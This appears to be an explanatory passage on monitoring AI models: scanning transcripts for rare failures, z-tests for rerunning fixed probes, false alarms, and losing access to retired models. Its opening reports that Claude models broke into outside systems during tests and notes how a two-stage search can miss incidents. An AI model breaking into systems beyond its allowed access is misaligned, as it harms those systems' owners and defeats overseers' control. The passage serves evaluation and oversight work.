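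Finding very rare failures requires searching far more records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search, conducted after Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (about 1.9%). Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

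The transcripts included records of tests and training. Anthropic does not describe them as customers' conversations, but a provider could search customers' conversations in the same way. Such a search can miss cases. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. In a two-stage search, the second stage also can't recover cases the first did not flag.

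Outside monitors usually can't see a provider's traffic. They can ask volunteers to share their conversations, as the MIT and Penn State researchers did, but the 38 volunteers in that study may not be typical of a chatbot's users.

### Rerunning fixed probes

To keep a map current, a monitor can send the same probes at regular intervals, with the same settings and judge, and compare the failure rates. Suppose the rate for one pattern rises from 12% to 20%. To see whether this could easily be chance, the monitor computes

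*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁)/√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, *p̄* is their average, and *n* is the number of probes in each round. If nothing has changed, *z* will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time.

| Probes per round | Failures in the two rounds | *z* | Chance of detecting a true rise from 12% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 and 10 | 1.1 | about 19% |
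| 300 | 36 and 60 | 2.7 | about 76% |

The rise is statistically significant with 300 probes but not with 50. Even with 300 probes, the test would miss a true rise of this size about a quarter of the time.

The formula treats the two rounds as separate samples. If both rounds use the same probes, the monitor can get a more sensitive test by counting the probes whose results changed, because this removes the differences in difficulty between probes. For example, if 30 of the 36 original failures recur, 6 become successes, and 30 probes fail for the first time, *z* is (30 − 6)/√(30 + 6) = 4.

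False alarms become more likely as the map grows. With 20 independent entries and no real change, at least one will pass the 1.96 threshold in about 64% of rounds. The monitor should therefore test an apparent change on new questions before updating the map.

A confirmed change may still have come from the judge or the monitor's software. If the monitor has kept the old replies, it can have the current judge grade both the old and new ones. It can also rerun the probes on an open model that it stores unchanged on its own computers. If that model's failure rate changes too, the cause is probably in the test set-up. ChatGPT-4o's stable results served as a similar check in the comparison between August and October.

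In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) withdraws a finding from an earlier version of the study that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were "structurally inaccessible". The most likely cause was a 60-second limit in the test program, which recorded slower replies as failed connections. A fixed time limit could also make a newer model look worse just because it reasons for longer.

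Fixed probes can become too easy if they appear in later training data. The monitor should keep them private and add new questions each round. If the target improves on the old probes but not on comparable new ones, it has probably learned the probes.

Zhao suggests light monitoring between full assessments, with rules set in advance for when to reassess, such as when the model or system prompt is new or when users' requests change. A new model requires measuring the failure rates again. If only the mix of requests has changed, reweighting the existing rates may be enough, provided the map already covers those requests.

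### When the provider retires a model

A monitor can't rerun its probes once the provider has withdrawn the model. Sarkar tested eight open models through a commercial service between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the service had retired four of them, along with six others that the study named. Other researchers might still run copies of open models elsewhere, perhaps with different settings, but outsiders usually have no copy of a closed model once its provider retires it.

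Sarkar asked the models several times to list the rules and conditions in each prompt, to see whether they gave the same list each time. The conclusions could still be checked against the 293 saved outputs after the models became unavailable. The ranking reliably identified the least consistent model but not the most consistent one. When Sarkar resampled the prompts, the least consistent model stayed last in 99% of the samples, but the most consistent stayed first in only 68%.

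A monitor can't use saved replies to learn how a model would have responded to prompts it was never sent. Suppose a monitor has recorded how often a model accepts false premises but has never varied the requested length of the reply. If the provider then retires the model, the monitor can grade the old replies again, but it can no longer find out whether asking for 50 words would have made the error more common.
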